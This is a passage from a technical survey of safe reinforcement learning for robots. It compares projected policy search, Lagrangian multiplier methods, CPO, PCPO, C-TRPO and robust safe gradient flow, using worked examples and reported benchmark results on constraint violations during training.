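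The safety limits capped the sum of the absolute values of certain pairs of gains at a fixed number, which was meant to limit the forces on the upper arm bone. Each limit, |k₁| + |k₂| ≤ c, is equivalent to four linear inequalities, one for each combination of signs, so it fits the form Aθ ≤ b.

The study compared an unconstrained natural actor-critic with two projected versions, one using the Fisher matrix and the other Euclidean distance. Each method had ten runs of a million rollouts, and the study compared their average returns over the last 250,000 rollouts. The unconstrained search earned the highest return, followed by the Fisher projection and then the Euclidean projection.

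The unconstrained search achieved the highest return because it could leave the safe region. The gains it found reached the target quickly and with little total muscle force, but they can cause the spikes of shoulder force mentioned earlier. The safety limits therefore account for the gap between it and the Fisher projection. They don't explain the gap between the two projected versions, since both obeyed the same limits. Thomas and colleagues attribute that gap to the mismatch between the natural gradient and Euclidean distance. They suspect that the Fisher version came close to the best return possible within the limits, although the experiment did not measure that best return independently.

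The simulated shoulder can't dislocate, so we can't tell from the results whether the limits on the gains would protect a patient. The learning runs were also far longer than any patient could tolerate. The study used a million two-second reaches, which would take 23 days without a break, to compare final results, and it did not try to tune or compare learning speeds. Reviewers of the paper by Thomas and colleagues found its experiments limited and said it lacked details such as the step sizes, which makes it hard to check how much worse the Euclidean projection performed.

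### Many tasks with shared parameters

A robot may need different gains for each tool it handles, and learning every set from scratch takes many rollouts. *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret* (Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton, 2015) presents a method that learns many tasks one after another, reuses what it has learned, and projects each task's policy parameters back onto a safe set.

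The method assumes that the parameters of task t have the form

θ_t = L s_t

All tasks share the columns of the matrix L, and s_t contains the coefficients for combining those columns in one task. In the joint example, L could have the columns (100, 10) and (0, 2). A task with coefficients (1.2, 0) would use the gains (120, 12). Each task also has its own linear limits, A_t θ_t ≤ b_t.

Sharing creates a new danger, because an update for one task can change the controllers of all the others. If learning a second task changed the first column of L to (120, 12), the first task's gains would become (144, 14.4), which are unstable, even though the robot hadn't practised that task again. The projection therefore enforces the limits of every task seen so far.

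In each round, the program receives a task and collects rollouts. It improves L and the coefficients by policy gradient without regard to safety, then looks for the nearest L and coefficients that satisfy all the limits. It measures distance by a Bregman divergence, which Mahadevan and colleagues describe as the gap between a convex function φ at x and its straight-line estimate from another point y:

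D(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − ∇φ(y)ᵀ(x − y)

With φ(x) = ½xᵀGx, this is half the squared distance under G, so the projection of Thomas and colleagues is a special case. Bou Ammar and colleagues start with a φ that includes the losses from all earlier rounds. Because this would take too much computation, they replace each loss with a linear approximation around the last safe solution. This leaves φ as a weighted sum of the squared entries of L and the coefficients.

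The projection is still difficult because the safety limits involve the product of two unknowns, L and s_t. The method solves for one while holding the other fixed. With the coefficients s_t fixed, it updates L using a semidefinite program, which optimises over matrices with restricted eigenvalues. These restrictions prevent the shared columns of L from vanishing or growing without bound. This step controls the length of each task's parameter vector but not its direction, so it can't enforce the safety limits alone.

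With L fixed, a second-order cone program, which can include limits on the length of vectors, then finds coefficients that satisfy

A_t L s_t = b_t − c_t

Every entry of the slack c_t must be positive, so each task stays strictly inside its limits. A cap on the length of c_t keeps the solutions in a bounded region. Because the program solves for L and the coefficients in turn, it may return a safe combination that isn't the nearest one.

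Bou Ammar and colleagues also prove that regret grows at most in proportion to √R, where regret is the total loss over R rounds minus the total loss of the best fixed safe parameters over the same rounds. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound on average regret per round falls to a tenth. They say that earlier lifelong methods had regret proportional to R, so the average regret of those methods didn't approach zero as the rounds increased.

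The theorem uses a linear approximation of the losses around each successive solution. It also assumes Gaussian policies with a maximum action size, although a true Gaussian has no maximum. The constant in front of √R grows as the number of tasks increases and as the exploration noise shrinks. In the proof, halving the standard deviation of the noise makes the main factor 16 times larger. Regret measures lost performance but not constraint violations, so low regret is not evidence of safety. Safety depends on the projection and on the limits themselves.

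In the theorem, every task also starts with coefficients of zero, and therefore with policy parameters of zero. This is safe only if zero satisfies the task's limits. The joint's limits in the previous section required both gains to be at least 1, so zero gains would violate them from the start.

### Springs, poles and quadrotors

Bou Ammar and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a mass attached to a spring and damper, a pole balanced on a cart, and a quadrotor. They created ten tasks for each system by changing physical properties such as mass or inertia. In every round, the program ran 50 rollouts of 150 steps each on one task. The number of rounds ranged from 150 for the mass to 10,000 for the quadrotor.

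They compared the new method with an ordinary natural actor-critic, which learned each task separately, and with PG-ELLA, an earlier lifelong method that shares parameters but has no safety limits. On the mass and the pole, the new method started with better controllers and improved faster than both, even though the ordinary learner received 50 extra rollouts per iteration. Alternating between L and the coefficients more times per round, up to 100, improved the results further.

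Those comparisons used tasks without safety limits. In separate tests with limits, Bou Ammar and colleagues plotted two policy parameters during learning. The new method kept them inside the specified region, while the other two could leave it. This confirms that the projection works as intended, but it doesn't show how much the limits reduced return.

The quadrotor experiments used a simulation model that engineers had already verified and used to control physical quadrotors. The controller set the speeds of four rotors from six measurements related to stability. Learning started with parameters from a linear-quadratic regulator rather than random ones. The new method again outperformed the others on tasks without limits. On tasks with limits, it had safe parameters after one observation, compared with 545 for the ordinary learner and 510 for PG-ELLA.

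The contrast is less impressive than it looks because neither comparison method received the safety limits, so their parameters became safe only when the search for a higher return happened to reach safe values. Projected parameters satisfy the limits by design, starting with the first projection. If each observation again consisted of 50 rollouts, the robot would also have flown 50 times before that projection, and on a physical quadrotor the initial controller would have to be safe for all 50 flights.

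### Cost and linear limits

*Constrained Policy Optimization* argues against this method on the grounds that solving a semidefinite program inside the learning loop takes too much computation for deep reinforcement learning, and that safety limits that are linear in the policy parameters are too restrictive.

Projecting with a full matrix takes too much memory and computation for large networks. Bou Ammar and colleagues give each task a square matrix A_t with one row and one column per policy parameter. For a network with a million weights, this matrix would have a trillion entries and take up about 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry. A full Fisher matrix has the same dimensions, so the quadratic program of Thomas and colleagues would need as much memory. Even a computer that could store the matrices would have to solve the program again after every update.

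Linear limits also don't suit neural networks, because a short list of linear inequalities doesn't describe which weights are safe. The method of Thomas and colleagues requires only that the safe set be closed and convex, so its boundary can be curved, but both of their case studies used simple limits on a few gains. One reviewer asked for an example with nonlinear limits and a discussion of how much computation the projection would take.

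Neither objection matters much for a PD controller. A quadratic program with two gains takes negligible computing time, and linear limits are often enough.

### Projecting the gradient instead of the parameters

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards* (2007), Uchibe and Doya describe a related method that doesn't need a known safe set of parameters. The program maximises one average reward while keeping other average rewards above set thresholds. For example, a threshold on the average reward for avoiding collisions limits how often the robot may collide. Under these constraints, the edge of the allowed region is unknown and usually curved, so the program has to estimate it from rollouts.

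After each rollout, the program estimates every average reward and its gradient. It identifies the active constraints, which are those that the policy has reached or broken, and places their gradients in the columns of a matrix N. It then multiplies the gradient of the main reward by

P = I − N(NᵀN)⁻¹Nᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. This removes every part of the step that would change an active constraint, at least for small steps. For the joint on its limit, the step (40, 4) would become (39.7, −2.0), which leaves k_p + 20k_d unchanged. If the policy has already broken a constraint, the program adds a second move, at right angles to the first, that leads back towards the allowed region.

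This method can get stuck where the active constraints cancel the whole gradient, even though the program could improve by moving away from one of them into the allowed region. Uchibe and Doya detect this case with Lagrange multipliers, which measure how each constraint affects the best direction. The program then drops one constraint from the active set and tries again.

The method was tested on a decision problem with three states, three actions, one main reward and three constraints. In 20 runs of 10,000 rollouts each, it satisfied the constraints early and gradually raised the main reward. A simpler method followed the gradient of a constraint whenever the policy broke it, and otherwise followed the gradient of the main reward. It took longer to satisfy the constraints and failed to maximise the main reward, because it rarely followed the main reward's gradient. Adding all the rewards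 together produced the highest main reward, but the resulting policy broke one of the constraints.

In a second simulation, a two-link arm with limits on its joint angles learned to touch objects, with a penalty for touching a star-shaped one. The arm touched the star at first and learned to avoid it only after about 1,000 rollouts. With a stricter threshold, it learned to seek out a square object that earned a positive reward. The simulation ignored the arm's dynamics, so touching the star had no physical consequences.

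*Constrained Policy Optimization* argues that gradient projection can't prevent a policy from becoming unsafe, as the arm's contacts with the star illustrate. The program reacts only after estimating from rollouts that the policy has reached or broken a limit. A step along the tangent of a curved edge can also cross it. Projecting onto a known parameter set avoids both problems because the program can check the gains before the robot moves, but someone must find that set first. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* later returned to a two-stage update for policies with constraints. The next section covers limits on expected cost.

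### When projected parameters are still unsafe

Projection guarantees only that the parameters lie in the set the engineer specified. If that set is based on the wrong model, projection can replace a safe controller with an unsafe one. This risk is greatest at the edge of the set, where projection puts the parameters whenever the gradient keeps pointing outward. For example, if the arm's inertia drops by 10% or more, every setting on the joint's limit of 360 becomes unstable. In the balancing study, the best gains lay inside the safe region, so the search could end away from the edge. In the arm study, the best gains lay outside it, so a projected search probably ended on or near the edge.

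The set must also be closed, meaning that it includes its edge. The set of all stable gains usually isn't closed, because errors don't die out when the gains are exactly on the stability limit. Unstable gains then have no nearest stable point to project onto, since another stable point is always closer. The engineer therefore has to leave a margin between the safe set and the stability limit.

If the safe set isn't convex, it may have several points nearest to an update. The pair of interacting joints from the previous section is stable when ab < 1. If an update reaches (3, 3), the nearest points on the edge under Euclidean distance are about (2.62, 0.38) and (0.38, 2.62). A tiny difference in the update determines which one the program picks, and the two controllers behave quite differently. The proof that a search with a matched projection stops at the right points also no longer applies.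 The engineer can project onto a smaller convex set instead, with the losses described in the previous section.

Biased gradient estimates cause a different failure. The projection accepts any point, so the parameters stay in the safe set, but the search may settle in the wrong part of it. Thomas and colleagues note that many natural actor-critics follow biased estimates of the natural gradient, which are not necessarily compatible with their projection, so they used an unbiased version of their learning algorithm in both case studies. The quadrotor experiments used the episodic natural actor-critic, which they list as biased. An engineer who sees no safety violations during training could easily miss this problem, because the only sign of it is a lower return than the safe set allows.

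Exploration noise can undermine the guarantee even when the set is right and the gradients are exact. The projection limits the controller's output but not the action noise the program adds to it. Suppose the joint runs at (120, 12) and the program adds Gaussian torque noise with a standard deviation of 2 newton-metres. In about 3% of 500-step rollouts, at least one command will differ from the controller's output by more than 8 newton-metres. Over 100 rollouts, the chance of at least one such command is 96%. Reducing the noise can't rule out such commands, so the engineer has to cap the command itself, as the arm study did by keeping each muscle's stimulation between 0 and 1.

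With parameter noise, the program can project each random draw onto the safe set before the robot runs it. For the joint at (100, 12), with noise of standard deviation 3 on k_d, this prevents the robot from running unstable gains. But about 37% of the draws violate the limit of 360, and the projection moves all of them to the edge of the set. If the program computes the gradient as though the robot had used the original draws, the estimate is biased. The engineer can avoid much of this bias by reducing the noise near the edge.

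## Limiting expected cost in neural-network policies

Projecting gains works because an engineer can describe the safe gains before learning starts. She can't describe the safe weights of a neural network this way, so she can instead limit the average cost of a rollout, as in the CMDP of the first section. The learning program can then no longer check a policy before the robot runs it. It has to predict the policy's cost from earlier rollouts, and the prediction can be wrong.

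### Why nobody can list the safe weights

A network with two hidden units is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose it must produce the torque u = −10x for a joint, where x is the joint's angle error. Each unit multiplies x by an input weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by an output weight. The first unit has input weight 1 and output weight −10 and handles positive errors, while the second has weights −1 and 10 and handles negative ones. (The calculations in this section's examples are again the author's own.)

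Swapping the two units changes all four weights but leaves the controller unchanged. Halfway between the two settings, every weight is zero, and so is the torque. A robot that needs this torque to stay upright would fall, even though both original settings are safe. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ such orderings, and a convex set containing them all would also contain the useless mixtures between them. An engineer could try to describe a region around one ordering, but she would have to know how every weight affects the motion.

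Expected cost is much simpler as a function of behaviour. Let d(s, a) be the share of time the robot spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted. The expected cost is proportional to the sum of d(s, a)c(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in these shares. *Embedding Safety into RL* explains that the safe shares therefore form a convex set with flat sides, at least when there are finitely many states and actions. The program can't set the shares directly, because they also depend on the robot's physics, but it can estimate how a change in the policy would alter the cost.

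The estimate uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a). This is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy π, compared with following π from the start. If J_C is the expected discounted cost, a new policy π′ has a cost of about

J_C(π′) ≈ J_C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

This average uses actions from the new policy but states from rollouts of the old one. The formula is accurate for small changes in the policy. But if the new policy moves the elbow to angles the old one never reached, the rollouts contain no data on what happens there.

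### A multiplier on the cost

The Lagrangian method combines return and cost into one objective:

J(θ) − λ(J_C(θ) − d)

The program changes the policy parameters θ to raise this objective. After each batch of rollouts, it also updates the multiplier λ, with a learning rate α:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(θ) − d))

The multiplier rises while the cost is above its limit d, and the policy updates then put more weight on reducing cost. It falls while the cost is below the limit. Two common algorithms of this kind are PPO-Lag, which adds a multiplier to PPO, and TRPO-Lag, which adds one to trust region policy optimization (TRPO). TRPO limits the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies in each update.

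The multiplier λ responds late to excess cost. Suppose moving the elbow faster increases the return but makes the elbow overshoot more often. The cost c is the average number of time steps the elbow spends past 1.2 radians, the return is 10c − 0.25c², and the cost limit is 5. For simplicity, the program adjusts c directly. Each update changes c by 0.4 times the slope of the combined objective, and λ by 0.25 times the excess cost. If λ were 7.5, the best choice of c would be exactly 5.

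| Update | Average cost (limit 5) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 12.7 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 10.8 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 11.4 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 11.9 |
| 15 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| 25 | 7.8 | 6.3 |

The cost passes the limit while the multiplier is still zero, stays above it for ten updates and peaks at two and a half times the limit. By then the multiplier is growing quickly, and it overshoots too, which reduces the cost almost to zero but also removes most of the return. A second, smaller oscillation follows. The oscillations eventually die out in this example, but they never would if the multiplier's learning rate were twice as high. On a physical robot, each row of the table would be a policy that the robot ran.

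A high starting multiplier delays the problem. *Constrained Policy Optimization* reports that a starting value of 1,000 kept the cost within its limit in simulations of a point mass, but the return could be much lower. The multiplier also falls while a policy is safe, so it may be too small when the policy changes. A simulated four-legged robot roughly met its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and the cost spiked.

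Choosing a fixed multiplier by hand is also hard. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant accumulated very large costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. Learning the multiplier avoids this search, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may violate its constraints while the multiplier adapts, and that physical systems often need additional safeguards.

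### Faster corrections

The multiplier adds up past violations, just as the integral term of a PID controller adds up past errors. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the resulting instability a broadly recognised problem and describes an established remedy, the PID Lagrangian method. This method updates the multiplier with a full PID controller, whose proportional term responds to the current excess and whose derivative term responds to how fast the cost is changing. In the elbow example, adding the current excess to the multiplier whenever the cost is above 5 lowers the peak from 12.7 to 9.3 and nearly removes the second wave. The cost still passes the limit at update 2 because there is no excess to correct before then.

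How far the policy has to move to become safe again also depends on how steeply the cost changes. If the cost is 3 above its limit and changes by 10 per unit of movement in the weights, the policy has to move about 0.3 units. If the cost changes by only 0.5 per unit, the policy has to move about 6 units. An ordinary Lagrangian correction is the multiplier times the cost gradient, so with the same multiplier it is 20 times as long in the first case, even though the policy has less far to move. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a second correction divided by the squared length of the gradient, which makes it short on steep slopes and long on flat ones. This correction is zero whenever the policy meets the limit, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal. The paper reports faster recovery from violations, but the correction starts only after a violation has occurred.

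Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that choosing the best multiplier λ exactly, instead of adjusting it gradually, leads to "bang-bang" responses. For a fixed policy, the objective is linear in λ, so the best λ is zero when the cost is under the limit and the largest allowed value when it is over. Their method avoids these jumps and met its average cost budget in all six test settings.

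*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a control loop and estimates the disturbances that push the cost off target. Its update includes the ordinary and PID multiplier updates as special cases. Its experiments are all in simulation, and it leaves real robots to future work. Many 2026 papers still propose ways to damp the multiplier, which suggests that nobody has fully solved the problem.

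### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) predicts the cost of an update before making it. Let x be the change in the weights, g the gradient of the return, b the gradient of the cost, and c = J_C − d the current excess, which is negative for a safe policy. H is the Fisher matrix, under yet another letter. CPO solves

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

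The first constraint is a linear approximation of the cost limit. The second is the trust region, which keeps the step short enough for the approximation to be useful.

Suppose the policy has only two weights, H is the identity matrix and δ is 0.5, so the trust region is a circle of radius 1. The return rises by 3 per unit of the first weight and by 4 per unit of the second. The cost rises by 5 per unit of the second weight and doesn't depend on the first. The current cost is 2, and the limit is 5. Without the limit, the best step is (0.6, 0.8), which raises the predicted return by 5 and the predicted cost to 6. CPO instead takes the step (0.8, 0.6), which raises the predicted return by 4.8 and the predicted cost to exactly 5.

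A real network may have thousands or millions of weights, but with one cost limit CPO needs to find only two multipliers, one for each constraint. It computes both from scratch in every update, so earlier values can't make them lag. Storing the full matrix H made projection impractical for large networks. CPO avoids this by using the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of H with vectors. Finally, a line search shortens the step until estimates from the rollouts meet both constraints.

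Sometimes no step meets both. If the cost in the example were 12, the second weight would have to fall by 1.4, which is outside the circle. CPO then ignores the return and uses the whole trust region to reduce cost:

θ_new = θ − √(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b

In this example, that step is (0, −1), which lowers the predicted cost to 7. The policy is still unsafe, and the robot has to run it to collect data for the next update.

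*Constrained Policy Optimization* compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that used the same trust region. A simulated point mass, the ant and a simple humanoid had to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone. The point mass and the ant also had to collect apples and avoid bombs. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it. However, the curves average five or ten runs, so they could look steady even if individual runs swung above and below the limit at different times.

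In most of these tests, CPO also limited a stricter cost than the true one, adding a learned model's estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed time. This safety margin almost offset the approximation errors. Without it, the true cost was still near the limit.

### How loose the worst-case bound is

CPO comes with a bound on how far one update can exceed the limit. If the current policy and the new one are related by the exact version of the update, then

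J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's action has in any state. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a trust region of 0.01, √(2δ) is about 0.141 and 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. The bound becomes

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + 1,400ε

If each unsafe time step has a cost of 1, a policy's discounted cost is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100, even if the robot is always unsafe. With a limit of 5 and an ε of 0.07, the bound is 103, which is above that maximum and so rules out nothing. Yet an ε of 0.07 is small, since it means that even in the worst state, the new policy's next action adds an expected 0.07 unsafe steps. To guarantee a cost of at most 6, ε would have to be below about 0.0007.

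At this discount factor, roughly the next 100 steps matter. The factor of 10,000 arises because the action can change at each of them, and each change can affect the states for another 100 steps. Reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, makes the trust region smaller but cuts the slack only to 140ε, although ε usually shrinks too when the policy changes less.

The bound helps explain the disagreement, mentioned in the first section, about whether CPO guarantees safety during training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* contains three versions of the update. The first adds the possible prediction error to the cost before comparing it with the limit, which guarantees that every policy is safe if the starting policy is. But its steps are tiny. With a margin of 3 and an ε of 0.1, the KL divergence could be at most about 0.000005, roughly 2,000 times smaller than a trust region of 0.01 allows. The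 second version replaces the error term with the trust region and has only the loose bound. The third, used in the experiments, also replaces the exact quantities with straight-line approximations and estimates from rollouts. Neither proof covers this version, and the paper's abstract uses the more cautious phrase "near-constraint satisfaction".

### Taking the step first and projecting afterwards

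Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO) first takes the best TRPO step for the return, ignoring the cost, and then moves the policy to the nearest point that meets the linearized cost limit. In the two-weight example, the first step leads to (0.6, 0.8) and the projection to (0.6, 0.6). The predicted cost is 5, as with CPO, but the return rises by 4.2 instead of 4.8 because the projection leaves room in the trust region that PCPO doesn't use.

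PCPO differs more from CPO when the policy is already unsafe. At a cost of 12, the return step again leads to (0.6, 0.8), and the projection then moves the second weight to −1.4. The predicted cost after one update is 5, compared with 7 for CPO. But the total step is 1.52 units long, about 50% longer than the trust region allows, and the straight-line prediction becomes less reliable as the step gets longer.

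The theory reflects this trade-off. For a safe starting policy, *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* proves the same worst-case bound as CPO. For an unsafe one, its bound replaces δ with

δ + e² / (2bᵀH⁻¹b)

where e is the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit. In the example this raises δ from 0.5 to 1.48, which makes the slack 1.7 times as large for the same ε.

The projection can measure distance with the Fisher matrix or with Euclidean distance. Since the first step follows the natural gradient, the Euclidean version is the mismatched combination that Thomas and colleagues warned about, and the two versions can settle on different policies. In the experiments, the Fisher version improved the return more steadily, but the Euclidean version satisfied the limits better, probably because a badly estimated Fisher matrix can send the cost correction in the wrong direction.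 This risk is greater with thousands of weights than with two gains.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* tested its method, PCPO, on the circle and gathering tasks from the CPO study and on two traffic simulations, with five runs each. On average, PCPO had 3.5 times fewer violations than earlier methods and earned about 15% more reward. For the same gain in reward, it had 66 times less constraint violation than CPO on the point-mass circle task and 15 times less on the point-mass gathering task.

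### A trust region without unsafe policies

CPO tends to reach the edge of the safe set at full speed, because the cost limit has no effect on a step until the step would cross it. *Embedding Safety into RL* proposes Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), which changes how the trust region measures distance. Let m be the margin that is left below the cost limit and A the predicted rise in cost. C-TRPO measures the size of an update by

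KL divergence + β[(m − A) ln((m − A)/m) + A]

and treats any policy whose predicted cost is past the limit as infinitely far away. The number β determines how strongly the extra term counts. The trust region then contains no policy with a predicted violation, and it gets narrower in the direction of rising cost as the margin shrinks.

With β = 1 and a trust region of 0.01, C-TRPO lets the predicted cost rise by at most 0.24 in one update when the current cost is 3 below its limit, and by at most 0.04 when it is 0.1 below. CPO could raise the predicted cost all the way to the limit in either case if the KL divergence stayed within the trust region. Near the cost limit, C-TRPO therefore tends to move along the limit instead of towards it. As β approaches zero, C-TRPO becomes CPO.

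If the program could measure this distance exactly and started from a safe policy, it would never choose an unsafe one. *Embedding Safety into RL* also proves safety for an idealised version that changes the policy continuously instead of in steps, assuming that the parameters can represent every possible policy. Neither guarantee holds for a real implementation, because the exact distance depends on the cost of a policy that the robot hasn't run yet. C-TRPO therefore has to use the same kind of prediction as CPO. Its worst-case bound is somewhat tighter than CPO's but depends on the discount factor in the same way.

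C-TRPO therefore also needs a recovery step. Once the estimated cost passes the limit, the program only reduces cost, and in the experiments it resumed the search for return when the cost had fallen to 80% of the limit. This gap keeps the policy from staying so close to the limit that a small error makes it unsafe again. CPO also had fewer violations with this rule, but still more than C-TRPO without it. In a test on one task, noisy cost estimates increased violations. Robust safe gradient flow, explained in the next section, is also designed to keep every policy feasible.

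### Violations measured during training

*Embedding Safety into RL* compares safety during training using cost regret, which is the total cost above the limit, summed over all training iterations. Iterations below the limit do not reduce this total. In the elbow example, the first wave alone produces a cost regret of 48.

The study trained ten algorithms on eight simulated tasks, with five runs of 10 million time steps each. In four tasks, robots had to move fast without breaking a speed limit, and in the other four they had to navigate without entering unsafe areas. The table gives the total published cost regret of seven of the algorithms on each group of tasks. P3O is a version of PPO with a penalty for predicted violations.

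| Algorithm | Cost regret, four speed-limit tasks | Cost regret, four navigation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 12,316 | 37,477 |
| TRPO-Lag | 12,506 | 22,156 |
| PID Lagrangian | 8,074 | 10,044 |
| CPO | 6,151 | 13,548 |
| PCPO | 1,811 | 15,892 |
| C-TRPO | 1,592 | 12,852 |
| P3O | 253 | 15,548 |

On the speed-limit tasks, C-TRPO had about a quarter of CPO's cost regret and an eighth of TRPO-Lag's. On the navigation tasks, its cost regret was only 5% lower than CPO's, and the PID Lagrangian method did best. One difficult task accounts for half of C-TRPO's navigation total and more than three-quarters of P3O's. Even so, reshaping the trust region clearly helps much more on some problems than on others. It may help less when the untrained policy already breaks the limit, because the algorithm then has to start with recovery steps.

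A robot can also have low regret because it did little. On one navigation task, P3O earned a return of 0.9, compared with 29.8 for CPO. PCPO earned about half of CPO's return on two of the speed-limit tasks, although its own paper reports a 15% advantage in reward. TRPO-Lag's final policies were safe on average, so comparing only the final policies would have hidden its violations during training.

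Other recent comparisons also show that violations are still common early in training. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) tracks the episode violation rate on four simulated robots and compares its method, CCPO, with CPO, PPO-Lag, P3O and others. On two of the robots, CCPO's rate fell quickly early in training and then stayed low. On the other two, a four-legged robot and a racing car, the paper describes low rates only towards the end. CCPO's violation rate was below 0.5% on two tasks, with returns close to the best of the other methods, but on the racing car, keeping the rate low reduced its return.

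*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) penalises a policy before its cost reaches the limit. The method shares the abbreviation PCPO with another method. On a simulated ant with a speed limit, it had far fewer violations and smaller oscillations than TRPO-Lag, but no clear advantage in reward. Its cost fell gradually during training.

These comparisons all come from teams proposing one of the methods. Shared code makes them somewhat easier to trust. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, adapted all its rival algorithms from the public library OmniSafe. But each team still chooses its own tasks, limits and measures. Belouadah and colleagues proposed two useful measures for training: how often violations occur and how long a policy takes to become safe again. The benchmark suite *SafeOR-Gym*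 (2025) plots constraint violations throughout training for eight algorithms, including CPO and TRPO-Lag, but its tasks come from operations research. A robot maker would learn more from a similar test on hardware, where delays, wear and sensor noise make the cost harder to predict.

### Failures that an average permits

Even if an algorithm kept the expected cost below its limit in every update, rare failures would still add up, because the limit applies only to the average. If each broken gear has a cost of 1 and nothing else counts, a limit of 0.01 allows one failure in 100 rollouts. Over 1,000 rollouts at that rate, the robot would break ten gears on average and have a 0.004% chance of breaking none.

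*SB-TRPO* (2025), a study of hard constraints, shows how many unsafe episodes can remain. With TRPO-Lag, the probability of a safe episode ranged from 33% for a simulated swimmer to 89% for a car that had to push an object. CPO had lower average costs than TRPO-Lag on all seven tasks, but its return was negative on the four that involved pushing an object or reaching a goal, so some of its safety probably came from not doing the tasks.

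Discounting weakens the limit further. CPO, PCPO and C-TRPO all limit a discounted cost, so if γ is 0.99, a violation at step 400 counts 1.8% as much as one at the start. The elbow could press against its stop for the last 200 steps of every 500-step rollout and still stay within a limit of 5, with a discounted cost of 4.2. The motor heats up just as much at the end of a rollout as at the beginning. An engineer can raise the discount factor, but raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the slack in CPO's worst-case bound about 100 times larger for the same ε.

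An engineer can also lower the limit on expected cost. For a 95% chance of getting through 1,000 rollouts without a broken gear, the failure rate must be at most about one in 19,500 rollouts. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 58,000 rollouts without a failure. At 20 seconds each, those rollouts would take more than 13 days of continuous operation, and the result would apply only to the policy tested, which the next update would replace.

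## Choosing update steps that keep every policy feasible

CPO allows an update to use up the whole margin below the cost limit, so a small prediction error can make the next policy unsafe. Other methods shorten or turn each step according to the margin that is left, so that in theory every policy from the first update to the last stays feasible. They know the constraint only through rollouts, and most of their practical difficulty comes from the number of rollouts this takes. (The calculations in the examples are again the author's own.)

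### Robust safe gradient flow

Let V(θ) be the expected cost minus its limit, so that V is negative for a feasible policy and zero at the limit. Robust safe gradient flow (RSGF), which Mestres and colleagues used to train the Unitree G1, looks for the direction ξ that is closest to the gradient of the return and satisfies one condition:

minimise ‖ξ − ∇J(θ)‖² subject to αV(θ) + ∇V(θ)ᵀξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

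The policy parameters then move to θ + hξ, where h is the step size and α and β are positive numbers that the engineer chooses. In the condition, ∇Vᵀξ is the predicted rise in cost, and αV determines how much of the margin the step may use. The quadratic term keeps part of the margin in reserve because the cost may curve upwards along the step.

Suppose there is one parameter, V is −0.2, its gradient is 1, and α and β are both 1. The return alone would call for a step of 1. The condition becomes

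−0.2 + ξ + ½ξ² ≤ 0

and the largest step that satisfies it is √1.4 − 1, or about 0.18. At the limit, where V is zero, the condition allows only steps between −2 and 0, so the parameter stays where it is. If V is 0.2, and the policy therefore already infeasible, the parameter has to move back by at least 0.23.

With several parameters, the step can change direction instead of stopping. The allowed directions form a ball, and the program projects the return gradient onto it. In the previous section's two-weight example, the return gradient was (3, 4) and the cost gradient was (0, 5). If the cost is at its limit, the allowed direction nearest to the return gradient is about (1.58, −0.26). Changing the first weight still raises the return, while the second weight moves back slightly to compensate for possible curvature in the cost.

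A short calculation explains why the next policy is feasible. If the gradient of V changes by at most L per unit of movement, then

V(θ + hξ) ≤ (1 − αh)V(θ) − (h/2)(β − Lh)‖ξ‖²

When h is smaller than both 1/α and β/L, the first term stays at or below zero and the second can only lower V. One update can therefore use up at most a fraction αh of the margin. With α = 1 and h = 0.5, a margin of 0.2 shrinks to 0.1 at worst, and the same argument applies to the next update. To choose h, the engineer needs an upper bound on L, which is hard to establish for a neural network on a real robot.

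### What estimation does to the guarantee

The program has to estimate V and both gradients from rollouts. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy is feasible, then with high probability no later policy has a V above

c̄ = ζ + ε + (√n·ζ′ + ε)² / (2α(β − Lh))

Here n is the number of policy parameters and ε is the tolerance for sampling error. ζ is the largest bias (error that doesn't average out) in the estimated cost, and ζ′ is the largest bias in any one entry of its gradient. If the first policy is infeasible, the violation shrinks towards c̄ over the updates.

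More rollouts reduce ε but not the bias. If α and β are 1, Lh is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, then c̄ is 0.11 without bias. With 100,000 parameters and a bias of 0.001 in each gradient entry, c̄ rises to 0.27, and even unlimited rollouts would lower it only to 0.10. The engineer could compensate by tightening the cost limit by c̄, but she would have to know the biases. Standard algorithms such as PPO accept some bias in return for less noisy estimates.

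### The price in rollouts

For this guarantee, each update requires at least

N = (2nB²/ε²) · ln(4n/δ)

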